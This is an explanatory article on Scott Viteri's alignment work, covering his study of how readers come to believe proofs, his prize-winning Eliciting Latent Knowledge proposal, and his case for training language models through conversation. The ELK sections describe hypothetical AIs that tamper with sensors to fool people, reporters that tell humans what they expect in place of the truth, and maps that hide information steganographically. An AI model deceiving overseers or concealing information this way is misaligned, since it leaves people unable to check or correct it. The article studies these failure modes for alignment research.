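# Scott Viteri's communication-based and predictive approaches to language model alignment

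## Viteri's background and his study of how people come to believe proofs

Scott Viteri is a computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. His work includes a study of how people come to believe mathematical proofs, a proposal for finding out what an AI knows (which won $10,000 in a 2022 contest), essays on raising language models through conversation, and a training method that makes a model answer from its written reasoning alone.

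Viteri earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and electrical engineering at MIT in 2018. He then spent most of a year at Carnegie Mellon University with Simon DeDeo, a researcher in social and decision sciences, studying interactive theorem proving, in which a mathematician builds a proof with the help of software that checks every step. In 2019 he moved to Stanford, where he became a doctoral student of Clark Barrett and worked on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. He left that field for alignment in January 2022 because, he writes in his CV, he believed alignment to be "the most morally significant project that I could be working on".

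That CV dates from his fourth year as a doctoral student. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, recommended a grant of $153,820 to Stanford for alignment research by Barrett and Viteri. His most recent paper, *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024), still gives the authors' affiliation as Stanford's computer science department. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, published it in 2026.

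### Prediction loss and KL divergence

Viteri's AI work relies on two quantities. A language model is a neural network that reads text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers train it by showing it text and adjusting it to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. The *prediction loss* on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model gave probability 0.5 to the token that followed, the loss is $-\ln 0.5$, or about 0.69. At probability 0.9 the loss is 0.11, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. A lower loss is better, and confident mistakes produce a high loss.

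The *KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution $Q$ is from another, $P$:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. Suppose two words are equally likely to come next, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The model's divergence from the truth is then about 0.51, which is the difference between its average loss of 1.20 and a perfect predictor's 0.69. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ here gives 0.37, so the order matters.

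### The paradox of long proofs

Before Viteri switched to alignment, he and DeDeo studied how people come to believe proofs. *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs* (Viteri and DeDeo, 2020) starts from an argument of David Hume's. If a reader misjudges one step in a hundred, a chain of 100 steps is wholly correct with probability $0.99^{100}$, about 37%. Even at one error in a thousand, a chain of more than 700 steps is more likely to have failed than not. Proofs run to many thousands of steps when every inference is spelled out, so by this argument mathematicians should trust theorems less than they trust ordinary beliefs, which they plainly don't.

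Viteri and DeDeo's solution depends on distinguishing how a proof establishes its conclusion from how a reader becomes convinced that it has done so. A proof runs from axioms to theorem, but a reader's confidence can also move backward. If a lemma leads to something she already has good reason to believe, the lemma looks more credible. They call this backward inference abduction, following the philosopher Charles Peirce. Also, few proofs are chains. Claims cite several earlier claims, and one lemma may support many later ones, so a conclusion often has more than one line of support.

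How much can a second line of support buy? Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, the first version of the paper, give the formula. A single chain of $2k$ steps fails with probability $1-(1-\epsilon)^{2k}$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate per step. Two independent lines of $k$ steps each, both leading to the same conclusion, leave it unsupported only if both fail, which has probability $(1-(1-\epsilon)^k)^2$. With 1% error and $k=50$, the chance of failure drops from 63% to 16%. (Journal readers got a revised text: *Cognition* published the paper in 2022.)

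### The belief model

In the model every claim in a proof is a node, and a link joins two claims wherever one cites the other. At any moment the reader holds each claim to be either true or false. The probability of a whole pattern of such judgements is

$$P(\{t_i\}) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_{i,j} J_{ij}\, t_i t_j\Big)$$

Here $t_i$ is the truth value of claim $i$, $J_{ij}$ is non-zero when claim $i$ relies on claim $j$, and $\beta$ sets how much linked claims influence each other. Physicists call this the Ising model and use it for magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way. The paper gives the truth values as one and zero, but its error formula requires the physicists' usual $+1$ and $-1$. With those values, two linked claims make the pattern more probable when both are true or both are false.

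Viteri and DeDeo did not pick the formula for its physics. They asked for a model in which belief in a claim depends only on the claims directly linked to it, in which separate pieces of support add up on a logarithmic scale (as they do in Bayesian models of cognition), and which assumes nothing further. Those requirements single this one out. The strength $\beta$ translates into an error rate per inference,

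$$\epsilon = \frac{1}{1+e^{2\beta}}$$

so that $\beta = 0$ is coin-flipping, $\beta \approx 1.1$ is a 10% error rate and $\beta \approx 2.3$ is 1%.

To find the typical patterns, they simulate a reader who goes over the proof claim by claim, looking at each about ten times. If changing her mind about a claim would bring it into line with most of its neighbours, she changes it. If not, she changes it anyway with probability $e^{-2\beta D}/(1+e^{-2\beta D})$, where $D$ is the number of neighbours that agree with the claim now minus the number that would agree after the change. Suppose a claim has two premises and two consequences, and she accepts one of each and rejects the others. Then $D$ is zero, and she changes her mind half the time. If three of the four neighbours agree with the claim, $D$ is 2, and at a 10% error rate she changes her mind about once in 82 times. Her degree of belief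 in a claim is the share of the time she holds it true. She starts out mildly charitable, in that each claim has a 75% chance of looking true to her before she weighs any links.

Deduction (support from premises) and abduction (support from consequences) thus count equally, though the model can also give them different strengths, $\beta_{\mathrm{dep}}$ and $\beta_{\mathrm{imp}}$ respectively. The model represents logic only loosely, since each premise adds some support by itself even when a deduction needs two. Viteri and DeDeo acknowledge this and mean to describe the heuristics of a fallible reader.

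The phase transition depends on the number of paths between claims. Along a single path, influence fades exponentially. In a simple chain with error rate $\epsilon$, each link passes on a fraction $1-2\epsilon$ of the influence, so at a 10% error rate about a tenth survives ten links. But in a densely cross-linked network, the number of paths between two claims can grow exponentially with distance. Once that growth balances the fading, a claim can influence others at any distance, and the reader tends to reach one verdict on the whole network. A small improvement in her reliability then moves her from doubt to near-certainty, much as a small drop in temperature makes a piece of iron magnetic. Viteri and DeDeo call this an *epistemic phase transition*. Past that point, extra length helps because a bigger network has more paths.

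### The proofs and their networks

Their main data are 48 proofs written in Coq, a proof assistant whose proofs are programs that a computer can check. The proofs range from the Pythagorean theorem to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and the Four Color Theorem. The researchers unfolded each program into a tree of expressions and merged identical pieces to get a network running from axioms up to the theorem. Most of the networks have between 10,000 and 30,000 nodes, partly because the researchers stopped unfolding once a network passed 10,000. They also added five networks built by hand from human texts: Euclid's *Elements*, Apollonius's *Conics*, Herstein's textbook *Topics in Algebra*, Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and a 2015 paper in group theory by Orlik and Strauch.

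The human networks are much smaller than the Coq networks. Euclid has 475 nodes in the hand-built version and 174,597 in Coq. Nobody reads proofs at either level of detail, and Viteri and DeDeo call their use of Coq partly opportunistic. They argue that a property that appears at both levels probably also holds at the level in between, where people reason.

The networks do have a similar structure. A typical claim in the Four Color proof cites about three others, and few cite many more. The number of later claims that depend on a given claim varies far more. Fewer than 1% of claims have more than ten dependents, but a handful have hundreds of times the average. The number of dependents $d$ follows a power law, $P(d) \propto d^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ averaging 2.15 across the machine proofs. The networks also contain modules, which are clusters of claims with more links among themselves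 than to the rest. Viteri and DeDeo compare the networks with an existing model of growth by copying, in which each new node links to some older nodes and then to some of the nodes those depend on. The model produces a similar exponent, and they read this as a sign that mathematicians build proofs by tinkering with earlier results and reusing their parts.

### Where confidence jumps

When deduction and abduction are equally strong, the jump in belief comes at an error rate of very roughly 10%. For a theorem about perfect numbers in the *Elements*, belief rises from 0.5 when each inference is as likely to be wrong as right to nearly 1 when the error rate is 1%. At a 1% error rate, the reader is more confident in the final theorem than in any single inference for 36 of the 48 Coq proofs, and her belief exceeds 0.999 for 21 of them. Her belief in the Four Color Theorem reaches 0.989. If that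 proof's 12,407 steps formed a single chain, the chance that it contained no errors would be about one in $10^{54}$.

Belief is lower for the modern human texts, reaching 0.957 for Herstein, 0.951 for Orlik and Strauch and 0.941 for Wiles. These figures are below the 0.99 reliability of one step but far above what a chain of steps would give (about 0.24 for the 142 nodes of Wiles's proof). Viteri and DeDeo attribute Wiles's score to his writing for experts. Such an author doesn't cite common lemmas every time he uses them, so the network lacks the hubs through which many paths would run. This may well be right, but it also means that the very high figures, except those for Euclid and Apollonius, come from proofs written in more detail than any human reads.

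Disbelief spreads through a network as easily as belief does, but modules limit its spread. In the simulations, a reader could reverse her view of a whole module more easily than her view of the same number of scattered claims, by a factor of around $e^{100}$ for ten claims. She can therefore settle one part of a proof while still doubting the rest. This fits mathematicians' habit of distinguishing local errors, which a specialist can fix, from global errors, which invalidate the whole argument. Viteri and DeDeo expect global errors to occur at the bottlenecks between modules.

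They call the other result the *abductive paradox*. For the Four Color Theorem, when deduction and abduction both have 10% error rates, the reader's final belief in the theorem is a little over 90%. Making her more confident in her abductive inferences raises that belief at first, but the effect reverses at around 99% confidence, and at 99.99% her belief is below 90%. When a reader trusts her intuition about the conclusion that much and the conclusion seems crazy to her, her doubt spreads to every step of the proof, and the axioms can't offset that doubt. Too much trust in deduction does similar damage, starting from the axioms.

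The paper's comparison with other kinds of network is limited. Viteri and DeDeo rely on theory for the claim that the transition cannot occur in chains or in tree-like networks that a few cuts would break apart. They did not run the model on random networks with as many nodes and links as the real proofs. This matters because random networks with several links per node also have such transitions, a standard result in statistical physics. The evidence therefore supports the claim that proofs are cross-linked enough for confidence to spread, but it doesn't show that their particular structure, the tinkering and reuse, produces the effect.

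### Certainty and truth

Viteri and DeDeo say that people could come to believe a false theorem in the same way. A flawed proof may lead to all sorts of reasonable-looking consequences, and mathematicians may then come to believe it "incorrectly but explosively". Viteri and DeDeo suggest that fatal errors might affect the network in a distinctive way and prevent the transition, but testing this would take a collection of invalid proofs, and all 48 of their Coq proofs passed the computer's check.

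Under the formula, reversing every truth value in the network leaves the probability of the pattern unchanged, so when the two kinds of support are equally strong, the links favour "all true" and "all false" equally. The reader's initial charitable bias tips the balance. When Viteri and DeDeo weakened that bias towards 50%, some simulated readers ended up rejecting everything, and others got stuck with some modules all true and some all false. Past the transition, the network makes a reader certain, but her starting point largely determines what she is certain of. Mathematicians may have good reason to be charitable towards a published proof, but the model takes that charity as an input and so can't justify it.

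The study's degrees of belief come from a simulation, not from tests on readers, and the evidence that people reason like this is indirect. Viteri and DeDeo cite research in mathematics education, including a study of advanced doctoral students who used computed examples to raise their confidence in a claim even after ample time with a valid proof. They also quote the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote to them that mathematicians who have absorbed a result are "not multiplying out probabilities of an oversight in each step". The abstract of a Santa Fe Institute talk on the study also presents remarks from practising mathematicians as validation of the model. Such testimony makes the model plausible, but people are often wrong about how they reached a belief, as Viteri and DeDeo point out.

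Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that being translatable into a formal system is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable to mathematicians, and that some incorrect attempts have been exceptionally valuable. They are writing about proof in general, but if they are right, a network extracted from a formal Coq proof may miss much of what convinces a human reader. The study would then have to rely more on the argument from two resolutions, which five small human networks can't easily support.

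Viteri and DeDeo conjecture that the same kind of confidence "may also be present, in latent form" in everyday claims, because people who have to justify a belief expand it into a network of reasons, and that network might grow by the same tinkering and reuse. The 2020 version of their paper included one text from outside mathematics, Spinoza's *Ethics*, which sets out a philosophy in the style of Euclid. At a 1% error rate, belief in its conclusion reached 0.906, the lowest figure for any text in that version. The later version leaves Spinoza out.

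## His proposal for translating an AI's knowledge into human terms

When Viteri moved into alignment, he first worked on a problem that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had published in December 2021. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and actuators. The AI includes a predictor, which takes a camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that would follow. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose videos are rated best.

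Some of those actions are too complicated for anyone to follow. A plan might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the video still appears to show the diamond in place. The predictor could hardly predict that video without representing the tampering somewhere in its internal state, so in some sense it knows about the tampering. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report truthfully what it knows when humans cannot check the answer.

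The obvious approach is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's internal state, using easy cases where people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would get all of these cases right. A *direct translator* translates the information in the predictor's internal state into human concepts. A *human simulator* answers with what a person watching the video would believe. They disagree only when someone has fooled the camera, in which case the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes. If the people labelling the training cases make a mistake, the human simulator fits the data better because it copies the mistake.

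### What the prize meant

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest for solutions in early 2022. According to its *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entrant had to describe a training strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had published. Doing so earned $5,000. An idea ARC had not considered could earn $50,000 if it looked promising enough or if a new idea was needed to defeat it. Promising ideas that ARC already knew about earned amounts in between.

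In the first round, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000, including $10,000 to Viteri. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* gives the number of winners as eight but lists only seven different names. By the end, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*.

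The prize meant that ARC judged the known counterexamples insufficient to defeat Viteri's proposal, not that it considered the problem solved. Nobody won $50,000. ARC also admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest.

### The exchange with Christiano and Dalrymple

By then Viteri had influenced another winner. In a comment under *ARC's first technical report*, the LessWrong post that announced the problem, he restated ELK in terms of functions. A camera maps states of the world to images, and many states produce the same image. A person who sees happy people on the screen has to guess which state produced the image, and will choose the one that seems most likely beforehand. But a model that predicts later images accurately must contain information about the true state, so one should be able to work backward from its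 predictions to that state.

Paul Christiano, who wrote the ELK report with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, replied that this was what ARC wanted to do but that "it's not clear how to do so". Viteri then suggested scoring each candidate state by how closely its real consequences matched the model's predictions. Christiano asked how anyone would get access to the true map from world states to video, which the scoring requires and nobody has (*All of scottviteri's Comments + Replies*).

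David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, built a different proposal on Viteri's comment. If the human and the machine share observations and actions, one can measure the distance between a human state and a machine state by comparing the futures each predicts under every course of action. One could then estimate how good a machine state is from the human states nearest to it, and attach a warning to any machine state with no human state nearby. A reply in the thread gave a counterexample in which the AI connects the camera and actuators to a box that simulates the human's own model of the vault. Every later observation then matches what the human expects, so the distance between the tampered state and the safe one is zero.

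ARC gave Dalrymple a retroactive prize of $5,000. In the comments under *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, he estimated that he would have been about half as likely to have the idea without Viteri's comment. He suggested giving Viteri 25% of the money, and believed ARC did so. The 25% comes from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory that averages what each person adds over every order they could have joined in. Viteri's comment adds nothing if it comes first and half the value if it comes second, which averages to a quarter.

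### Agents as read-eval-print loops

Viteri's own entry starts from a definition of an agent. Programmers often work at a prompt that reads a command, evaluates it, prints the result and waits for the next one, which they call a read-eval-print loop. In *REPL's* (2022) Viteri models an agent $X$ in the same way, with three functions:

- Read turns the state of the world into an observation $o_X$, and normally loses detail in doing so.
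- Eval takes the agent's internal state $s_X$ and the new observation, and returns an updated internal state.
- Print turns the internal state into an action.

The world then uses the action to produce its next state, and the loop repeats. The world fits the same pattern, since it "prints" the agent's observation and "evaluates" the agent's action. One commenter asked how this differs from the standard set-up in reinforcement learning. The two are close, but this definition has no reward and makes the internal state explicit, as the ELK proposal requires. Another commenter objected that the agent can do unlimited computation at every step without penalty.

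The contest entry, *Abstraction, Agents, and ELK*, calls the Eval function Predict and adds a function for what the agent expects to observe. It describes two agents, a human $H$ and a machine $M$, which watch the same world in lockstep. The human has a utility function $U$ that gives a value to each of her internal states (roughly, each way she might believe the world to be). Viteri wants the machine to act on those values, so he needs a function $F$ from machine states to human states, which he calls an *ontology map*. The value of a machine state $s$ is then $U(F(s))$.

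### How to learn the map

One could run many simulated histories, record which human state goes with which machine state, and train $F$ on the pairs. This fails in the cases that matter, where the machine has detected tampering and the human has not. The data then pair "the camera is lying" with "the diamond is safe", so $F$ learns to discard the information about tampering. In ARC's terms, it learns the human simulator.

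Viteri therefore ignores which states occur together and looks at how states change. Two concepts count as the same if they behave in the same way under transformation. In *REPL's and ELK*, a shorter account of the proposal, he compares this to looking at two unlabelled graphs of the same shape, where one can tell which nodes correspond from the arrows alone. The arrows here are the agents' predictions. Starting from a machine state $s$, there are two ways to reach a human state one step later. Either the machine predicts and $F$ translates the result, or $F$ translates first and the human predicts:

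$$s_1 = F(\mathrm{Predict}_M(s, o_M)), \qquad s_2 = \mathrm{Predict}_H(F(s), o_H)$$

Both observations come from the same underlying state of the world. Training adjusts $F$ to make the two results agree, by minimising

$$\mathrm{Dist}(s_1, s_2) + \lambda\,|U(s_1) - U(s_2)|$$

The second term, with weight $\lambda$, penalizes errors more where they affect something the human values. The contest entry defines the distance between two human states as the fewest prediction steps that lead from one to the other. Viteri chose this because a distance between lists of numbers would depend on how the machine encoded the human's states, and the machine could distort the encoding.

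Structure doesn't always determine a unique translation. In Viteri's simplest example, each agent has two states, Diamond and NoDiamond. If each state persists, the map that keeps the labels and the map that swaps them both have zero loss. The utility term doesn't distinguish between them, because it compares two states that $F$ has already translated, and a consistent swap affects both. In his other example, the states are the integers and both agents predict $x+1$ from $x$. Then $F(x) = x+k$ works for every integer $k$, since adding $k$ and then 1 is the same as adding 1 and then $k$.

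Viteri assumes that real states have so many connections that exact ties won't occur. He may be right, but his model of proofs had a similar tie, which was broken only because the reader started out charitable. The ontology map has no such starting point to break a tie, and swapping Diamond and NoDiamond is about the worst error it could make.

### The answers to ARC's counterexamples

ARC's contest page lists nine features of a hard case, and Viteri responds to each in turn. When the machine's picture of the world is far more detailed than the human's, many machine states map to one human state, so a change from one of those machine states to another translates to no change in the human's picture. When the two pictures are incompatible, he thinks matching the human's predictions for a few steps may be the best possible result. If training rarely reaches the states where the machine and the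 human disagree, he would train another model to find them.

The main test is a case where the machine predicts tampering but nothing looks suspicious to the human. Viteri answers that a human state in which someone has tampered with the camera has different neighbours from one in which nobody has, so the machine's state will match the right one. Each state has an outgoing arrow for every possible observation, including unlikely ones, which provides a lot of structure for matching states. ARC also asks about tampering that no later action could reveal. Viteri expects the map to separate those cases too, but adds, "I am unsure about this." His doubt is reasonable, because the box that simulates the human's model is such a case and removes most of the differences in later observations that his answer relies on.

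He makes a larger concession about tampering that has nothing in common with any kind humans can detect. If the human would mispredict even one step after learning the truth, he expects $F$ to learn a "white lie", a false human state that leads to the correct prediction. For example, suppose a person who knew the camera was hacked would expect the picture to flicker, but this hack causes no flicker. The person would predict the video better by believing that all is well, so training rewards $F$ for choosing that false belief, which is a failure for ELK.

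The problem extends beyond white lies, because a human simulator also minimises the loss. Suppose $F$ maps each machine state to what the human would actually believe at that moment. If the machine predicts first and $F$ then translates, the result is the human's next belief. If $F$ translates first and the human's own prediction function is then applied, the result is the same. The two results match exactly, with or without tampering, as long as the machine's state contains enough information to work out what she has seen. A direct translator can at best equal the simulator's loss, and its loss is higher whenever a human who knew the truth would still predict badly.

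Viteri points out that his training never uses the human's actual beliefs as targets. This removes the direct pressure toward the human simulator that co-occurrence creates, but the human simulator is still a perfect solution. He also considers the worry that $F$ might not need the machine's superior knowledge, and answers it with an equation that uses the inverse of $F$. An invertible map would have to preserve everything the machine knows, but no map from a rich set of states into a poorer one can be invertible. Later in the document, he explains why he no longer thinks $F$ has to be invertible.

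Readers of *REPL's and ELK* raised a more practical problem. One felt the proposal "sneakily avoids some of the hard parts" by assuming that we can find the state of the world according to the AI or the human. Another pointed out that $\mathrm{Predict}_H$ needs a complete human state as input. Nobody knows how to describe such a state to a real person and ask what she expects next, so one would first have to train a network to imitate a human. The contest entry more or less accepts this, since it treats the human's states as the machine's simulation of them.

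### The Game of Life experiment

Viteri described an experiment that he was running in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. It has two agents, a "human" and an "AI". The human sees only the majority value in each 5×5 square, while the AI sees the majority value in each 3×3 square and so has a more detailed view. Each agent learns to predict its own next observation, and then $F$ is trained to connect the two agents. Finally, the agents run side by side, and the AI uses $F$ to suggest beliefs to the human. The suggestions succeed if they help the human predict what it will see.

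This is a better test than the loss. A map that only copied the human's existing beliefs would give no improvement, so the experiment could expose a human simulator, though not white lies, which predict well by construction. Viteri's later account of ontology maps reports no results from the experiment and relies on diagrams and small worked examples.

### From one diagram to the next

In that later account he explains how he came to give up on the original aim. Leave out the observations, and write $T_M$ and $T_H$ for the functions that take each agent's state one step forward. His earliest design used two maps, $F$ from machine to human and $G$ back again, and trained them so that going through the human gave the same result as the machine's own step:

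$$G(T_H(F(s))) \approx T_M(s)$$

This allows *steganography*, hiding information in a message or state where a reader would not notice it. $F$ could store the whole machine state in a part of the human's beliefs that $T_H$ does not change, such as a few random bits about the position of one of Jupiter's moons. $G$ could then read the bits, recover the machine state and apply $T_M$ itself. The loss would be zero whatever the human believed about the diamond. The Alignment Research Center found the same weakness in a large family of contest entries that rewarded a reporter for giving answers a second AI could use. Such a reporter could hide information in its phrasing, or in answers about things no one can check, like events on the dark side of the moon.

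Viteri responded in the contest entry by using a single map, $F$. Without $G$, nothing can decode the hidden bits, and the requirement becomes $F(T_M(s)) \approx T_H(F(s))$. He compares this to the relation between quantum and Newtonian mechanics, where simplifying before or after letting time pass should give the same answer. Because there was no natural distance between states, he made the requirement trainable by having $F$ output a probability distribution over human states and measuring the mismatch by KL divergence. But this allows $F$ to send every machine state to the uniform distribution. If $T_H$ only shuffles the human states, it leaves that distribution unchanged, so $F$ meets the requirement even though its output gives the human no information about the machine's state. He could have penalised maps whose outputs were too alike, but he thought that ad hoc.

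So he went back to two maps and reversed their directions, keeping the probabilities. His test case is a system with five states, which cycles through states 0, 1 and 2 and separately swaps states 3 and 4. The other system has six states in a single cycle. He wanted training to find this map, with a row for each of the five states and a column for each of the six:

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 & \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac13 & 0 & \tfrac13 & 0 & \tfrac13 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac13 & 0 & \tfrac13 & 0 & \tfrac13 \end{pmatrix}$$

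The map sends state 0 to positions 0 and 3 with equal probability. One step around the six-cycle moves these to 1 and 4, where the map sends state 1. Similarly, the map sends state 3 to the even positions, and one step moves these to the odd positions, which represent state 4. The six-cycle therefore reproduces both smaller cycles, and the probabilities represent what each state in the smaller cycles leaves undetermined.

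The example works on paper, but realistic agents need nonlinear maps, and a nonlinear $F$ can hide as much as it likes in the exact values of the probabilities. Even with two states, the digits of a number like 0.5000173 can carry a message. Viteri concluded that the only protection comes from the limited capacity and built-in tendencies of the networks themselves. He dropped the probabilities and settled on a version in ordinary continuous spaces, in which the machine predicts the human:

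$$G(T_M(F(s))) \approx T_H(s)$$

He compares this to a calculator. $F$ is typing in the problem, $T_M$ is the calculator running, and $G$ is reading off the result, which must be the number you would have reached yourself. A machine that meets this condition can save people effort. But ELK was meant to draw out knowledge they could not have worked out themselves, and training the machine to match a person's own next state gives no way to do that.

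Erik Jenner, who also studies these diagrams, uses the single-map version for a different purpose. Viteri looks for a translation between two existing agents, while Jenner starts from one model and learns both a simpler model and the map to it. In reply to Viteri, he wrote that the simpler model need not be readable by humans, since he also wants to use it to detect when a network is working abnormally. He would rule out the constant map by choosing some information that matters and requiring the abstraction to keep it, for instance enough to predict that the original model performs well on certain inputs. This fix is sensible for Jenner's purpose but harder to apply to the diamond, because the information to keep is whether the diamond is really there, and in the hard cases nobody can supply the right answer.

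By then Viteri had come to think the human-simulator problem "basically unsolvable" for anyone trying to align a separate, superintelligent AI from the outside. He turned first to AI that extends a person's own thinking, then to training by conversation. His diagrams show a series of training objectives that each have an unwanted solution, but they do not prove that ELK is impossible, and ARC's researchers drew a more hopeful conclusion from similar failures. Soon after the contest, Xu estimated a chance of perhaps a third that a complete solution, one that works even in the worst case, exists. In June 2026, the *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* index page on LessWrong's mirror site still described ELK as an open problem, in wording taken largely from ARC's 2021 report.

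## His case for training language models through conversation

After giving up on translating a finished AI's knowledge from the outside, Viteri proposed shaping the AI while it learns by talking with it, an approach he calls *conversationism*. The usual way to teach a model what people want is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose which of two answers they prefer and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Each choice carries at most one bit of information. Viteri compares this to raising a child using only "yes" and "no", which he thinks would be slow and unkind.

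Conversation gives the model more information. If its average prediction loss on a parent's words is 2 nats per token, a 100-token reply contains about 290 bits that the model did not predict. Most of those bits concern wording and subject matter, though, and only a few may reflect what the parent cares about.

Viteri imagines starting with a "toddler", the six-billion-parameter open model GPT-J, and training it to predict what a chosen set of parents write in conversation with it. As it matures, it can ask to read parts of the internet or to talk with less carefully vetted people. At school age it talks with language models of about its own ability. Eventually people pay to talk to it, and it spends some of the money on conversations with people and models of its choice. Parents would mark their messages with a secret code so that nobody could impersonate them. GPT-J had already learned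 from a large body of web text before its release, so it would start out less like a toddler than the comparison suggests.

Viteri says the most obvious way the plan could fail is that skilled parents are expensive. His cheaper version is to fine-tune a GPT model on good parenting scripts and have this "GPT-Nanny" hold the conversations, while alignment researchers look for ways to get better parenting for the same money. Someone would still have to write the scripts and check how GPT-Nanny behaves in situations the scripts don't cover.

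### Mutual prediction

Viteri wants the conversation to go both ways, for a reason that comes from his work on ontology maps. Suppose a program needs many slow steps to compute a value, and a spare computer learns to predict that value from the program's earlier states. If the predictions are good enough, the program can use them and skip the steps. Two agents could do this for each other, each learning what to tell the other and when to rely on the answer. Viteri thinks the bandwidth between agents rises through this mutual prediction.

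He measures communication by its effect on the receiver, counting one bit each time a message halves the receiver's uncertainty. A message that reduces eight equally likely possibilities to one carries three bits, however long it is. A convincing lie also counts as communication by this measure, because it makes the receiver more certain. Prediction loss is a safer measure, since a receiver who believes a lie will predict badly when the truth is revealed.

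Viteri's idea of training language models through conversation grew out of a plan for brain implants. In *Research Direction*, he and his co-authors suggest reading a person's neural activity through electrodes, training a network to predict it, and writing the predictions back into the brain. Hardware from the implant company Neuralink had only about 3,000 electrodes for a brain of some 80 billion neurons, so the plan relies on the brain and the network learning together, with the brain learning which signals bring useful predictions in return. They estimate that recording as much data as GPT-3 learned from would take 17 years, though their own figures (5 trillion bits at 30,000 bits a second) give a little over five. They call the plan highly speculative and leave even the simplest experiment, with two artificial networks, to future work.

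### Why upbringing should matter

Conversationism can only work if training shapes an AI's character. In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Viteri says he thinks that for a sufficiently capable AI, nurture (the training data and procedure) matters more than nature (the hardware, network architecture and basic learning algorithm). He imagines an AI whose childhood resembles a human one in all the relevant ways, with a loving family and peers to play with. He expects most alignment researchers to disagree with him and think that this AI would still be alien.

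Viteri starts from the view that only a small range of minds work well. He therefore expects capable minds to have similar concepts, even though computers and brains differ in speed and perhaps in how they learn. For instance, accurate image classifiers tend to develop detectors for curves.

Viteri's next premise challenges the orthogonality thesis, the view held by many alignment researchers that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. He argues that values consist of concepts, since an AI that wants paperclips must have a concept of a paperclip. If the need to function well determines a mind's concepts, he asks, why wouldn't it also affect which of them the mind values? The question is fair, but it doesn't establish that the need to function well affects values, since a guard and a thief need equally accurate concepts of a diamond but want different things done with it.

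To connect function with good values, he imagines a history in which octopuses invented the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. They would first have needed computers, chip factories, worldwide supply chains and a way to agree on prices. All of this takes cooperation on a huge scale, which gets harder as groups grow and one defector can ruin things for everyone. Viteri notes that humanity's practical progress in cooperating in larger groups looks a lot like its moral progress in caring about more beings. He therefore expects the octopuses to have "reasonably human values" by then. In an appendix he admits that his argument is missing a step, because a civilisation devoted to paperclips might also coordinate very well, and he left that step to a later post.

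Viteri argues that alignment work is necessary even if good values win in the end, because computers are so fast that an AI could destroy people long before competition had made it wise. He thinks researchers should act as good parents and make sure that the AI gains wisdom before it gains power.

This premise greatly weakens the argument from the octopuses. If the pressure towards good values comes too late, it can't help with the AIs that people have to raise now. The case for upbringing then depends on the more direct claim that a model's training data largely determines what it is like.

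Viteri draws on the *bitter lesson*, Richard Sutton's observation that general methods that learn using ever more computing power have outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. Viteri says that reading about ancient Rome is a better way to predict what a language model will write about it than studying the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). He also wouldn't expect GPT-3 to behave very differently from an older type of network trained to the same loss.

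The Rome example is convincing for facts that a model repeats from its sources. It is less helpful for the ELK problem, where a model has information about tampering and may or may not report it. Two models could give identical answers about Caesar but differ in whether they would mislead the person asking.

Viteri doesn't think prediction explains everything people want. He told a reader that he was "not quite on board with prediction as human values". He thinks there is also some stage that sets targets, which need not be reinforcement learning. This leaves a large gap in a proposal whose main training signal is prediction error, because it still needs a source for those targets.

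### The State, Action and Observation loop

How would a model that only predicts text take part in a childhood? Viteri, who posts as scottviteri, answered this in the comments with a training loop. The model's prompt has separate sections for State, Action and Observation:

1. The model writes a State, which summarises what it needs to remember, and an Action, such as a message to a parent.
2. An Observation arrives, such as the parent's reply.
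3. The program starts a fresh prompt containing the previous State, and adjusts the weights so that the model would have predicted the Observation better.
4. The model writes a new State and Action, and the loop repeats.

If $s_t$ is the State and $o_{t+1}$ the next Observation, the loss is

$$L_t = -\ln P_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid s_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The model can't look back at the earlier conversation, so anything it needs for the prediction must be in its State or its weights. Viteri's later Markovian training uses a similar bottleneck.

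He also claimed that the model would come to make its surroundings more predictable, because gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts its weights) changes it less when its loss is low. A commenter called tailcalled objected that the simplest way for the model to do this would be to break its own sensors, which people don't do.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies brain-like AI, doubted that the effect exists. He imagined training a model on strings that begin with A. In 99.9% of them, a B and then ten random characters follow the A, and in the other 0.1%, only Cs follow. A model that steered toward predictable text would write C after the A. If the random characters are letters, they add about 33 to the loss, while the string of Cs adds almost nothing. But a model trained on this data will give B a probability of 99.9%, because the training rewards it only for matching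 the data.

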